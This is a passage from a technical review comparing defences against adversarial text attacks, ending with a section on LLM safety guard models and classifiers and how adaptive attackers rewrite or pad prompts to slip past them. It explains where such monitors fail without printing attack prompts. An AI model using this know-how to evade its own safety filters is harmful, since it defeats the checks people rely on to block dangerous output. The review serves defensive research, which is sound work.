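For two tokens with the vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, the direction is $(1, 0)$, and the tokens become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. This removes what they had in common and keeps what distinguishes them. The paper hypothesises that vectors spread more evenly in all directions leave fewer weak spots for an attack to exploit. It reports better robustness on most of the tasks, with similar clean accuracy. However, PuRe finds the direction with a randomised calculation, and the paper suggests that this randomness may itself help against attacks. A fair test would therefore let the attacker repeat queries.

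*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) covers far more kinds of attack. It compares smoothing methods, including CERT-ED, RanMASK and Text-CRS, with adversarial training methods such as TAVAT under 16 attacks and other alterations. Its classifiers detect machine-written text, so its ranking may not carry over to classifying topics or sentiment. Huang and colleagues also ran common text attacks as a supplement to their AdaptDel experiments, but they mainly compare certified radii.

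As of late 2026, no benchmark appears to have tested FreeLB++, smoothing and temperature scaling together against attacks that use calibrated scores.

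## Does robust classification beat detection and restoration when they are tested together?

When the same standard attack queries a restoration method and an adversarially trained classifier, restoration usually does about as well or better, with similar clean accuracy. Typing errors are an exception, where a robust classifier clearly does better. Several of the best-scoring defences are randomised, and the attacks in these tests did not average out that randomness, so the leads of those defences are probably too large. Researchers have hardly compared robust classifiers with detectors that only flag inputs, partly because the two produce different kinds of score.

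### Putting both on one scale

Researchers score detectors by attacks caught and false alarms, and robust classifiers by correct labels. To compare the two, someone has to decide what happens to a flagged text. An operator can reject it, have a person review it, or repair it and classify the result.

Suppose attackers have altered 1% of 10,000 incoming texts, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 altered texts and 495 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

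The table compares what the operator gets in each case. It assumes that the ordinary classifier labels 95% of honest texts correctly and mislabels every attacked text, while the robust classifier is right on 94% of honest texts and half of the attacked ones. It also assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the repair step leads to the correct label for 80% of flagged texts.

| Defence | Honest texts labelled correctly | Attacked texts labelled correctly | Attacked texts mislabelled |
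|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,405 | 0 | 100 |
| Detector, flagged texts rejected | 8,935 | 0 | 10 |
| Detector, flagged texts reviewed | 9,430 | 90 | 10 |
| Detector, flagged texts repaired | 9,331 | 72 | 28 |
| Robust classifier | 9,306 | 50 | 50 |

Rejecting flagged texts stops most of the attacks but also discards 470 correct answers. The robust classifier labels 50 more attacked texts correctly but 99 fewer clean ones, because it loses one point of clean accuracy and each point represents 99 texts. If every mistake did equal harm, having no defence would be better than every option in the table except human review. A defence is worth having when a mislabelled attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as when a spam filter lets through a fraudulent email.

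Many papers test detectors on sets where half the texts are attacked, which hides this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested MLMD, the detector that masks and refills each word, on 500 ordinary and 500 attacked texts. Its best accuracy was 98.4%. If its errors were evenly split between the two groups, then in 10,000 texts with 1% attacked, it would flag 98 attacked texts and 158 ordinary ones, so only 38% of its flags would be right. They also chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, but a stricter one would be better with so few attacks.

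*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines a score that works for both kinds of defence. A system succeeds on a text if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a given distance. Rejecting the original counts as an error, so a detector can't do well by flagging everything. The experiments below don't use this score and compare systems that return a label for every text, so they exclude detectors that only flag.

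### Attacks made for a different classifier

Several well-known methods have not been compared directly with a trained defence. Zhang and colleagues compared MLMD only with two other detectors, FGWS and WDR. Wang and colleagues compared RS&V, which votes over random synonym swaps, only with FGWS and DISP. *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, by Ge, Hu and Zhao, tested a restoration method that searches for the wording a language model scores as most natural. The method raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews altered by TextBugger from 14.8% to 88.3%, but it was compared only with a spelling corrector, another restorer and FGWS.

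Figures like these are far higher than those for adversarial training, but the tests were very different. On IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, RS&V raised BERT's accuracy to 89.1%, while FreeLB++, the best adversarial training method in the 2021 benchmark, reached 45.3%. Wang and colleagues altered the reviews to fool an undefended BERT and then gave them to RS&V. In the benchmark, TextFooler searched for changes that would fool the FreeLB++ classifier itself.

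Adversarial training also does very well on texts made to fool another model. Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained classifier, for example, correctly labelled 94% of such reviews. By a similar measure, RS&V recovered about 97% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler. The large gap between detection and adversarial training almost disappears on such texts.

Certified training also compares well with RS&V, allowing for the difference in tests. With a convolutional network, RS&V was 79.6% accurate on IMDB reviews that the genetic attack had altered to fool the undefended network. Jia and colleagues' certified network was 75.0% accurate under a genetic attack aimed at that certified network, with a proven minimum of 74.2%. RS&V was more accurate on unaltered reviews, at 86.3% against 81%.

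Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021) compared their method, SEPP, with adversarial training. SEPP compares a classifier's prediction with those of several other classifiers. If a small network classifies the prediction as wrong, SEPP replaces it with the average of the others' predictions. On IMDB reviews altered by the PWWS attack to fool a convolutional network, the network's accuracy was 22.9%. Adversarial training raised this to 89.6% and SEPP to 94.0%.

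However, nobody had attacked the other classifiers, and some were much better than the convolutional network. RoBERTa-large, for example, had 96.5% accuracy on clean reviews, compared with the network's 88.8%. Averaging the predictions of just these two gave 95.7% accuracy on the attacked reviews, which beats SEPP. The comparison therefore mostly measures the benefit of adding a stronger classifier that the attacker did not target.

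Nguyen-Son and colleagues ran a more even comparison on single-sentence film reviews, using six classifiers with ready-made weights. SEPP and adversarial training had almost the same accuracy on unaltered sentences, at 89.8% and 88.6%. On sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, SEPP scored 63.4% and adversarial training 54.5%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/88, which suggests that the test set had only 88 sentences, so SEPP's lead on the altered ones would be about eight sentences.

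### When the attack queries the whole system

A fairer test lets the attack query each defended system and search for changes that fool it. Hoang and colleagues tested their own defence, AdvFooler, this way, using the limits from the 2021 benchmark. They included one restoration method, Textual Manifold Defense (TMD), which trains a generative model on the embeddings of ordinary texts. TMD moves each new text's embedding to a nearby point that the model could have produced, which should remove some of the attack's effect.

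The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, along with the time each defence took to classify the IMDB test set.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 36.8% | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75 |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 49.9% | 92.3% | 28.9% | 75 |
| InfoBERT | 95.0% | 47.5% | 91.7% | 25.3% | 75 |
| ASCC | 90.1% | 41.2% | 88.5% | 16.9% | 90 |
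| SAFER | 94.4% | 46.7% | 92.1% | 50.5% | 1,772 |
| RanMASK | 90.1% | 54.6% | 92.6% | 35.8% | 1,752 |
| TMD | 94.4% | 51.6% | 92.1% | 45.1% | 100 |

TMD beat all three adversarial training methods on both datasets. Its lead over FreeLB on AG News is small enough to be chance, but on IMDB it is 16 points, with the same clean accuracy. The results against the smoothing methods are mixed. SAFER did better on IMDB, and RanMASK did better on AG News but lost 5 points of clean accuracy. Both took over 17 times as long as TMD. With RoBERTa as the classifier, TMD led on IMDB, at 66.4% against SAFER's 63.6%.

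The comparison leaves out FreeLB++. In the 2021 benchmark, which used the same limits, FreeLB++ scored 45.3% on IMDB and FreeLB scored 29.4%, close to its 28.9% here. TMD would probably have tied with FreeLB++.

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) did include FreeLB++, again with the 2021 limits. It also included two restoration methods that work on the text. RMLM combines a detector with a step that removes suspected changes, and ATINTER uses the language model T5 to rewrite the whole text. RSMI, the defence that adds noise and masks influential words, falls somewhere between robust training and restoration. DiffuseDef denoises the hidden states of a classifier that has already had robust training.

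| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 10.2% | 27.1% | 93.3% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.0% | 54.7% | 44.6% | 94.3% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| RMLM | 94.3% | 45.6% | 54.1% | 93.6% | 48.8% | 47.1% |
| ATINTER | 94.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 39.0% |
| RSMI | 94.3% | 52.6% | 55.4% | 90.9% | 60.0% | 51.1% |
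| DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 94.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 94.4% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| DiffuseDef on RSMI | 93.8% | 82.7% | 84.4% | 90.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% |

Neither approach did better in every test. Rewriting with ATINTER beat FreeLB++ on short news items but lost on long reviews, where it has far more text to rewrite. ATINTER's results are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 texts and a margin of error of up to 10 points. RMLM did slightly better than FreeLB++ on IMDB, while on AG News the better method depended on the attack. On unattacked text, ATINTER and RMLM were both within a point of FreeLB++'s accuracy.

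DiffuseDef is far ahead of everything else, but part of its lead may come from disrupting the attack rather than from restoration. It adds fresh random noise each time a text arrives, then averages ten denoised copies. Li and colleagues report that this makes it harder for an attack to find vulnerable words and brings the internal representation of an attacked text closer to that of the original. Only the second effect is restoration, and we can't tell how much each contributes because the attacker in these tests didn't repeat queries to average out the noise.

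### Mask-and-fill methods

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) introduced mask-and-fill purification, which uses BERT to fill the gaps. *MaskPure* improves on it by using separate models for filling and classifying, and compares both methods with adversarial training and RanMASK. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler with up to 50 synonyms per word. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

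| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 16.5% | 92.7% | 0.9% |
| FreeLB | 90.5% | 20.1% | 96.0% | 7.3% |
| FreeLB++ | – | – | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| Original mask-and-fill method | 90.6% | 34.9% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| RanMASK | 93.9% | 68.6% | – | – |
| MaskPure, averaged scores | 95.6% | 53.5% | – | – |
| MaskPure, vote shares | 95.6% | 69.3% | – | – |
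| MaskPure, winning label only | 95.6% | 84.0% | 94.0% | 64.0% |

The original mask-and-fill method appears to beat FreeLB++ by about 6 points on IMDB, and its real lead may be larger because it seems to have faced a stronger attack. The FreeLB++ figures are identical to those in the 2021 benchmark, where the attack left an undefended BERT with 10.3% accuracy, compared with 0.9% in the table. The table has no FreeLB++ result for AG News, but in the benchmark FreeLB++ has an accuracy of 51.5% under TextFooler and 95.1% on clean text. The original mask-and-fill method is well behind on both.

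Like SAFER and RanMASK, MaskPure gets its best result by hiding the scores. It masks 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the input. If eight copies get the label "sport", the system can return the average of the copies' scores, the vote share of 8/11, or "sport" with a confidence of 1. Accuracy on AG News rises from 53.5% when the system returns average scores to 84.0% when it returns only the label, with the same classifier and mask-filling model. The paper acknowledges that voting misleads greedy attacks and calls for attacks that can handle it.

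RanMASK's 68.6% also comes from voting, so it is comparable to MaskPure's 69.3%, and the two methods are practically tied. With averaged scores, MaskPure reaches 53.5%, close to the benchmark result for FreeLB++. The attack generated new texts for every version of MaskPure, which is fairer than reusing old ones, but the figures for the other defences came from earlier papers. MaskPure's IMDB results come from only 100 reviews.

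MaskPure's main practical advantage is that it works with an existing classifier and needs no adversarial training. RanMASK needs a classifier trained on masked text, which allows it to mask far more words and so certify robustness to more word changes. Its best reported median certified radius on AG News is five words, compared with two for MaskPure, though both figures are probably one too high. RanMASK's radii were measured with RoBERTa and MaskPure's with BERT, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

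### Typing errors

One comparison, on typing errors, has a clear winner. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, put a fixed encoding function $\alpha$ in front of a classifier $g$, so that the prediction for a text $x$ is $g(\alpha(x))$. The function maps a word and most of its possible misspellings to the same symbol. A developer can then train any kind of network on the encoded text in the ordinary way.

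This resembles a spelling corrector, but a corrector has to predict the intended word, and it passes its mistakes on to the classifier. The encoding function only has to give nearly all versions of a word the same symbol, and the classifier learns what the symbol means. However, some different words also share a symbol, so the classifier loses information about ordinary text.

The encoding also makes it possible to compute robust accuracy exactly. Suppose a ten-word sentence has thousands of permitted misspellings. Eight of the words each keep one symbol under every permitted misspelling, and the other two can each take one of two symbols. The sentence then has only $2 \times 2 = 4$ possible encodings. If the classifier labels all four correctly, no permitted misspelling of the sentence can fool it.

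On six language-understanding tasks, BERT with robust encodings averaged 71.3% accuracy against every typo in the threat model, while BERT with an earlier typo corrector averaged 35.3% under a simple greedy attack. The real gap could be larger but not smaller, because the greedy attack may have missed some successful misspellings, while the figure for robust encodings already covers the worst case. No other comparison in this section has such a strong result for one of its methods. But it covers only typos, so it is weak evidence about restoration methods that also handle synonyms.

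### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

Tramèr proves that noticing that something is wrong with a text isn't much easier than working out its correct label, at least if computing time is unlimited.

Suppose a detector is robust to four changed words on a text $x$, meaning that it labels $x$ correctly and either flags or correctly labels every version of $x$ with up to four changed words. We can use it to build a classifier that is robust to two changed words. When a text $\hat{x}$ arrives, the classifier does the following.

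1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it doesn't flag the text, return its label.
2. If it does, search all the texts within two changes of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector doesn't flag.
3. Return the detector's label for that text. If there is no such text, guess.

If the attacker has changed at most two words, this always gives the correct label. A text that passes in step 1 is within four changes of $x$, so its label is right. If the detector flags it, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself is within two changes of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find some other text $x'$ first, but

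$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le 2 + 2 = 4$$

where $d$ counts changed words. The detector is robust up to four changes, so its label for $x'$ is correct too. In general, a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ gives a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, for any measure of distance that obeys the inequality above. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

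The search makes the classifier impractical. A 44-word news item has 946 pairs of words. With 50 substitutes per word, the classifier might have to run the detector 2.4 million times to label one item. If any of 50,000 words could go in each position, the number would be about 2.4 trillion.

Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy on a standard image collection at a certain distance, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at half that distance must also exist. The best known classifier had about 79% at the smaller distance. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and later attacks completely broke many of these defences. Tramèr considers such claims implausible even though the search is slow, because the limit on robustness seemed to be the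 amount of training data, and the construction needs no extra data.

The theorem applies only if a detector handles every altered version of a text within a given distance, including those from an attacker who knows about the detector. Most results for text detectors don't show this, so the theorem can't be used to check them. A detector that catches 97% of TextFooler's altered texts may still miss others at the same distance. FGWS, for example, lost most of its benefit when the attacker could query it, so its high detection rates implied nothing about a robust classifier.

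The theorem applies directly to arbitrary word changes, but for synonym swaps the detector must also withstand synonyms of synonyms. If an attacker changes "film" to "picture", the search may try a synonym of "picture", such as "photograph", that isn't a permitted substitute for "film". The detector's guarantee doesn't cover the resulting text.

The theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast classifier with the matching robustness exists. A detector may also cover twice as many changes as a classifier, which is useful to an operator who can tolerate rejecting texts.

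A robust classifier can also serve as a detector. Tramèr proves that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector flags any text that has a differently labelled text within $\epsilon/2$. A certificate at that distance guarantees that no such neighbour exists, so it can replace a search for one. But a detector that relies on certificates also flags every unattacked text that lacks one. With CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%, the median certified radius on AG News was three words. A detector that accepted only texts certified for three edits could protect them against attacks of up to six edits, but it might reject nearly half of all ordinary news.

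### Using both together

The approaches change different parts of a system, so an operator can combine them. Hoang and colleagues tested one combination by adding AdvFooler's noise to classifiers that had already had robust training. AdvFooler neither detects nor repairs attacks, but the test shows what random noise alone can add to robust training. The table gives BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

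| Training | AG News | AG News, with noise | IMDB | IMDB, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 50.1% | 11.9% | 49.1% |
| FreeLB | 49.9% | 63.2% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
| InfoBERT | 47.5% | 64.8% | 25.3% | 51.7% |

On AG News, noise added about 13 points with or without FreeLB, so the two gains were additive. On IMDB, noise alone did almost as well as noise with robust training. Noise lowered clean accuracy by less than a point for the FreeLB and InfoBERT classifiers, but an attacker who repeated each query could probably undo much of the benefit of the noise.

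Under TextFooler, DiffuseDef raised the accuracy of FreeLB++ by 30 points on AG News and 38 on IMDB. Noise might account for a large part of this, since adding it to FreeLB gave gains of 13 and 21 points. DiffuseDef also reached nearly the same accuracy on IMDB whether it started from FreeLB++, which scored 44.2% on its own, or from RSMI, which scored 60.0%. The added layer and the averaging therefore seem to matter more than the training underneath, though confirming this would require a test on an ordinary BERT.

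No published experiment appears to put a separate detector in front of an adversarially trained classifier and attack both together. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe their detectors as complementary to robust training, but neither team tested the combination. In the example of 10,000 texts, the robust classifier mislabels 50 of the 100 attacked ones. If the detector still caught 90% of those, five would get through, compared with ten for the detector and an ordinary classifier. But that rate might change. An attacker has to change more words to fool a robust classifier, which could make the changes easier to spot, but an attacker who knows about the detector would choose changes that avoid it. The detector would also still flag 495 unattacked texts, because making the classifier more robust doesn't reduce a separate detector's false alarms.

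## Do these defences work for the safety filters of large language models?

A guard model is a text classifier that screens the prompts sent to a large language model, or the model's answers, for harmful content. The operator blocks whatever the guard flags. An attacker wants the guard to label as safe a prompt that a human reader would still call harmful, so a successful attack is an ordinary adversarial example.

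Most of the usual threat models limit how much of the text can change, so they are a poor fit for someone attacking a safety filter. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) object that such an attacker has no reason to hide the changes and can add text longer than the request itself. The attacker can also rewrite the whole prompt, as long as the language model still understands the request. Such a rewrite is closer to paraphrase than to synonym swapping, and no certificate based on word edits covers it.

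The defender does have one advantage, in that a guard only needs to resist attacks that make harmful prompts look harmless. Kumar and colleagues note that users have little reason to do the reverse. Researchers therefore report both recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags) and the pass rate (the share of harmless prompts that it lets through).

### Accuracy on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new and the rest came from published collections. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. All ten guards did worse on the new prompts, though the accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only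 6.5 percentage points.

The 33.8% has a margin of error of about 8 points because there were so few new prompts. The public set also included hundreds of ordinary conversations, while 135 of the new prompts were harmful. This difference in mix can't explain most of the gap. Even if Qwen3Guard passed every harmless prompt in the public set, it must have caught more than 80% of the harmful ones to reach 91.0%.

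Young suspects that the guards' developers had trained them on some of the public prompts. The new prompts were also written in a different style, which may have made them harder. In either case, a guard's score on a public benchmark is a poor guide to how it will handle unseen attacks.

Two guards, including Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. This can happen because many guards are language models that write their verdict as text, rather than classifiers that choose from a fixed list of outputs.

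### Training against an adversary that keeps changing

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied online adversarial training to a guard, starting from Qwen3Guard and producing DARWIN-Guard. While the guard trains, an automated adversary repeatedly searches for the rewritten prompts that the guard handles worst. The adversary may rewrite a prompt in any way that keeps its intent, and the guard improves with each round.

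1. The software draws a batch of harmful and harmless prompts with known labels.
2. The adversary rewrites each prompt and submits it to the current guard. It stops at the first rewrite that the guard mislabels. If it runs out of attempts, it keeps the last one.
3. Training updates the guard on both the rewritten prompts and the originals.
4. The adversary revises its collection of rewriting methods, using the guard's responses, and the loop starts again with the updated guard.

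If $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the rewrite and $y$ the correct label, the training loss for guard $G_\theta$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(G_\theta(\tilde{x}), y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(G_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

The second term keeps the guard accurate on ordinary prompts. Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives the two terms equal weight.

The adversary disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If every disguised prompt in training were harmful, the guard could lower its loss by flagging anything written in an unusual form. When Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless prompts, the guard passed 81.5% of everyday questions about physical objects, down from 98.8%, and 59.0% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, down from 80.0%. Leaving harmless prompts out of training altogether reduced these rates to 58.2% and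 25.0%. Recall rose in both cases, probably because the guard flagged more prompts of every kind.

Across nine collections of harmful prompts, DARWIN-Guard had an average recall of 95.0%, compared with 89.0% for the next best guard, YuFeng-XGuard, and 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. DARWIN-Guard also let through nearly all the prompts in six collections of ordinary harmless prompts. Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B had a recall of 69.5%, but in Young's tests Llama Guard models caught at most 21.8% of harmful prompts. Results for the same guard can therefore vary widely with the prompts and the test method.

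Qi and colleagues also trained guards with less adaptive adversaries, using the same number of examples and the same budget.

| Adversary used in training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None during training; one fixed set of attacked prompts | 89.6% |
| Attacks the current guard with 100 fixed methods | 90.3% |
| Attacks the current guard with 200 fixed methods | 92.5% |
| Keeps adding methods, but ignores the guard's responses when revising them | 91.7% |
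| Keeps adding methods and learns from the guard's responses | 95.0% |

The results agree with Ivgi and Berant's finding that attacking the current classifier during training works better than adding attacked texts once. But the nine test collections are fixed, and nobody wrote their prompts to fool DARWIN-Guard, so the 95.0% probably overstates its robustness. A harder test used families of attack that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training. Training reduced the success rate of these attacks from 54% against an early version of the guard to 26% against the final one.

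A separate detector may handle new kinds of attack less well than a retrained guard. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), a detector stopped all attacks from known families but missed 23.2% of those from unseen families, compared with 0.8% to 1.6% for a retrained guard.

Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, trained the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B to write a short analysis of each prompt before its verdict. They used 1,000 training examples, with analyses written by GPT-4o-mini. The model's recall on disguised harmful prompts rose from 51.3% to 92.1%, but its precision across the whole test (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) fell from 91.9% to 82.1%. They report that false alarms among the 945 harmless prompts rose from 34 to 142, although the published precision implies about 44 before training.

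Nearly all the new false alarms were on disguised harmless prompts. The published figures imply that the trained guard flagged more than a quarter of these, up from about 7%. DARWIN-Guard's disguised harmless prompts are meant to prevent this error. Reflect-Guard's training set also consisted mostly of harmful examples, with only 227 harmless ones.

### Giving paraphrases the same verdict

Guards can be inconsistent even when nobody is attacking them. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give an example of two refusals scored by a guard that screens a language model's answers. The guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

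Their training method needs no human labels.

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of an answer and then filters out any that change its meaning.
2. The guard gives each paraphrase a score $p_i$ between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe).
3. The software chooses a single target score $\hat{p}$ for the whole set.
4. Training reduces the average distance between the scores and the target, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}|$.

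Training guards towards the average score of a set of paraphrases made them more consistent but less accurate, partly because it pushed scores towards "safe". Suppose five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.95. Their average is 0.54, so the guard would learn to label all five safe, although it had rated three of them unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to whether the scores are skewed. If some are much higher than the main group, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, 0.32. If some are much lower, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is slightly below the middle.

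They trained six guards this way. The flip rate in the table is based on how often a guard labelled at least one paraphrase of an answer differently from the original. Accuracy is measured on a separate set of human-labelled answers.

| Guard | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
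| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

These flip rates overstate how common the problem is. Each averages the rates for answers the guard had rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, giving the three groups equal weight whatever their size. Fewer than 1% of the clearly safe answers flipped, even before training.

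The smaller ShieldGemma model became the most consistent of the six but was still wrong on about half the answers. The training target comes from the guard's own scores, so training can make a wrong verdict more stable.

Training also had mixed effects on consistency in styles absent from the training data, such as legal or Shakespearean English. For the larger Llama Guard, the flip rate among clearly unsafe answers fell from 58.3% to 37.0%, but among clearly safe ones it rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. For the larger Granite Guardian, the rate among clearly safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. The method trains on ordinary paraphrases of a model's answers and doesn't search for the worst ones, so these results are weak evidence about attackers who rewrite prompts.

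### What laboratories report about their own classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. They then added translations, paraphrases, automatically generated attacks and many harmless texts. One classifier screens the prompt, and another updates its score after every token of the answer, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

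With these classifiers, Claude refused over 95% of attacks that the team had kept out of training, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

Anthropic also had people try to break an earlier version. It invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this version refused far more harmless requests than the later one, so the 0.38-point increase in refusals does not apply to the system these people tested.

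Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute required with three changes. They replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, because an answer can look harmless without its question. They then put a lightweight classifier in front of a more compute-intensive one, which checks only what the lightweight one flags. Finally, they replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe.

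A probe reuses the numbers that the protected model computes while writing its answer. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe makes somewhat different mistakes from a separate classifier, so combining their scores works better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

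The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
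| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, but it is unclear whether robustness improved across the last three systems. The final system has the lowest rate of weaknesses, at 0.005 per thousand queries, but testers found only one weakness in it. A second would have doubled the rate and raised it above the rates of the previous two systems. The testers also had different incentives and attacked different Claude models. Experts working outside the reward programme did find methods that worked on all the questions for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

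A 0.05% refusal rate is one request in 2,000, far below the 10% false-positive rate at which researchers tested many of the earlier detectors.

Google DeepMind uses probes too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over all the tokens can miss a short harmful passage. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt each score 5 and the others score $-1$. The average is $-0.94$, which counts as harmless. One of their alternatives takes the highest score instead:

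$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\left(v_h^\top y_j\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is the model's processed internal state at token $j$, and each $v_h$ is a learned set of weights that responds to a different sign of harm. With one set of weights, the example scores 5 however much harmless text surrounds the passage. But a single odd token can trigger a false alarm, so another version averages over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum.

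Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as accurate as a full language model used as a guard. Using the language model only when the probe was uncertain gave a lower error than using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The probes make it affordable to screen every request, but the researchers state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

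### A certificate for added text

Kumar and colleagues used the one-sided nature of the problem to build erase-and-check, a certified filter that works with any existing guard. It can be used against an attacker who adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful prompt.

1. Run the guard on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the guard again. Repeat until $d$ tokens have gone.
3. Flag the prompt if the guard flagged any of these versions.

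If the attacker added 12 tokens, the version with 12 tokens deleted is exactly the original prompt. The filter therefore flags the attacked prompt whenever the guard would have flagged the original, whatever the attacker wrote. For a guard $h$ that returns 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", an added text $\alpha$ and the complete filter $EC$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[EC(P + \alpha)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_P\left[h(P)\right] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d$$

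where the average is over a set of harmful prompts $P$. Measuring the guard's recall on unattacked prompts is enough to obtain the certified recall, with no need to run an attack.

Erase-and-check can cover far more added text than randomized smoothing because only one of the versions of the prompt it checks has to look harmful. Randomized smoothing usually needs the correct label to keep a majority of the votes after an attack. For additions of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check had a certified recall of 92% with Llama 2 as the guard and 100% with DistilBERT, a small trained classifier. The smoothed GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of only about two tokens, though its certificate covered a different set of changes.

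Checking more versions of a prompt raises the risk of false alarms, because the guard may wrongly flag any one of them. Deleting words can also make a harmless prompt look worse, as when "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill". The DistilBERT guard learned to handle such fragments from examples in its training data. With up to 20 tokens deleted, the filter passed 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

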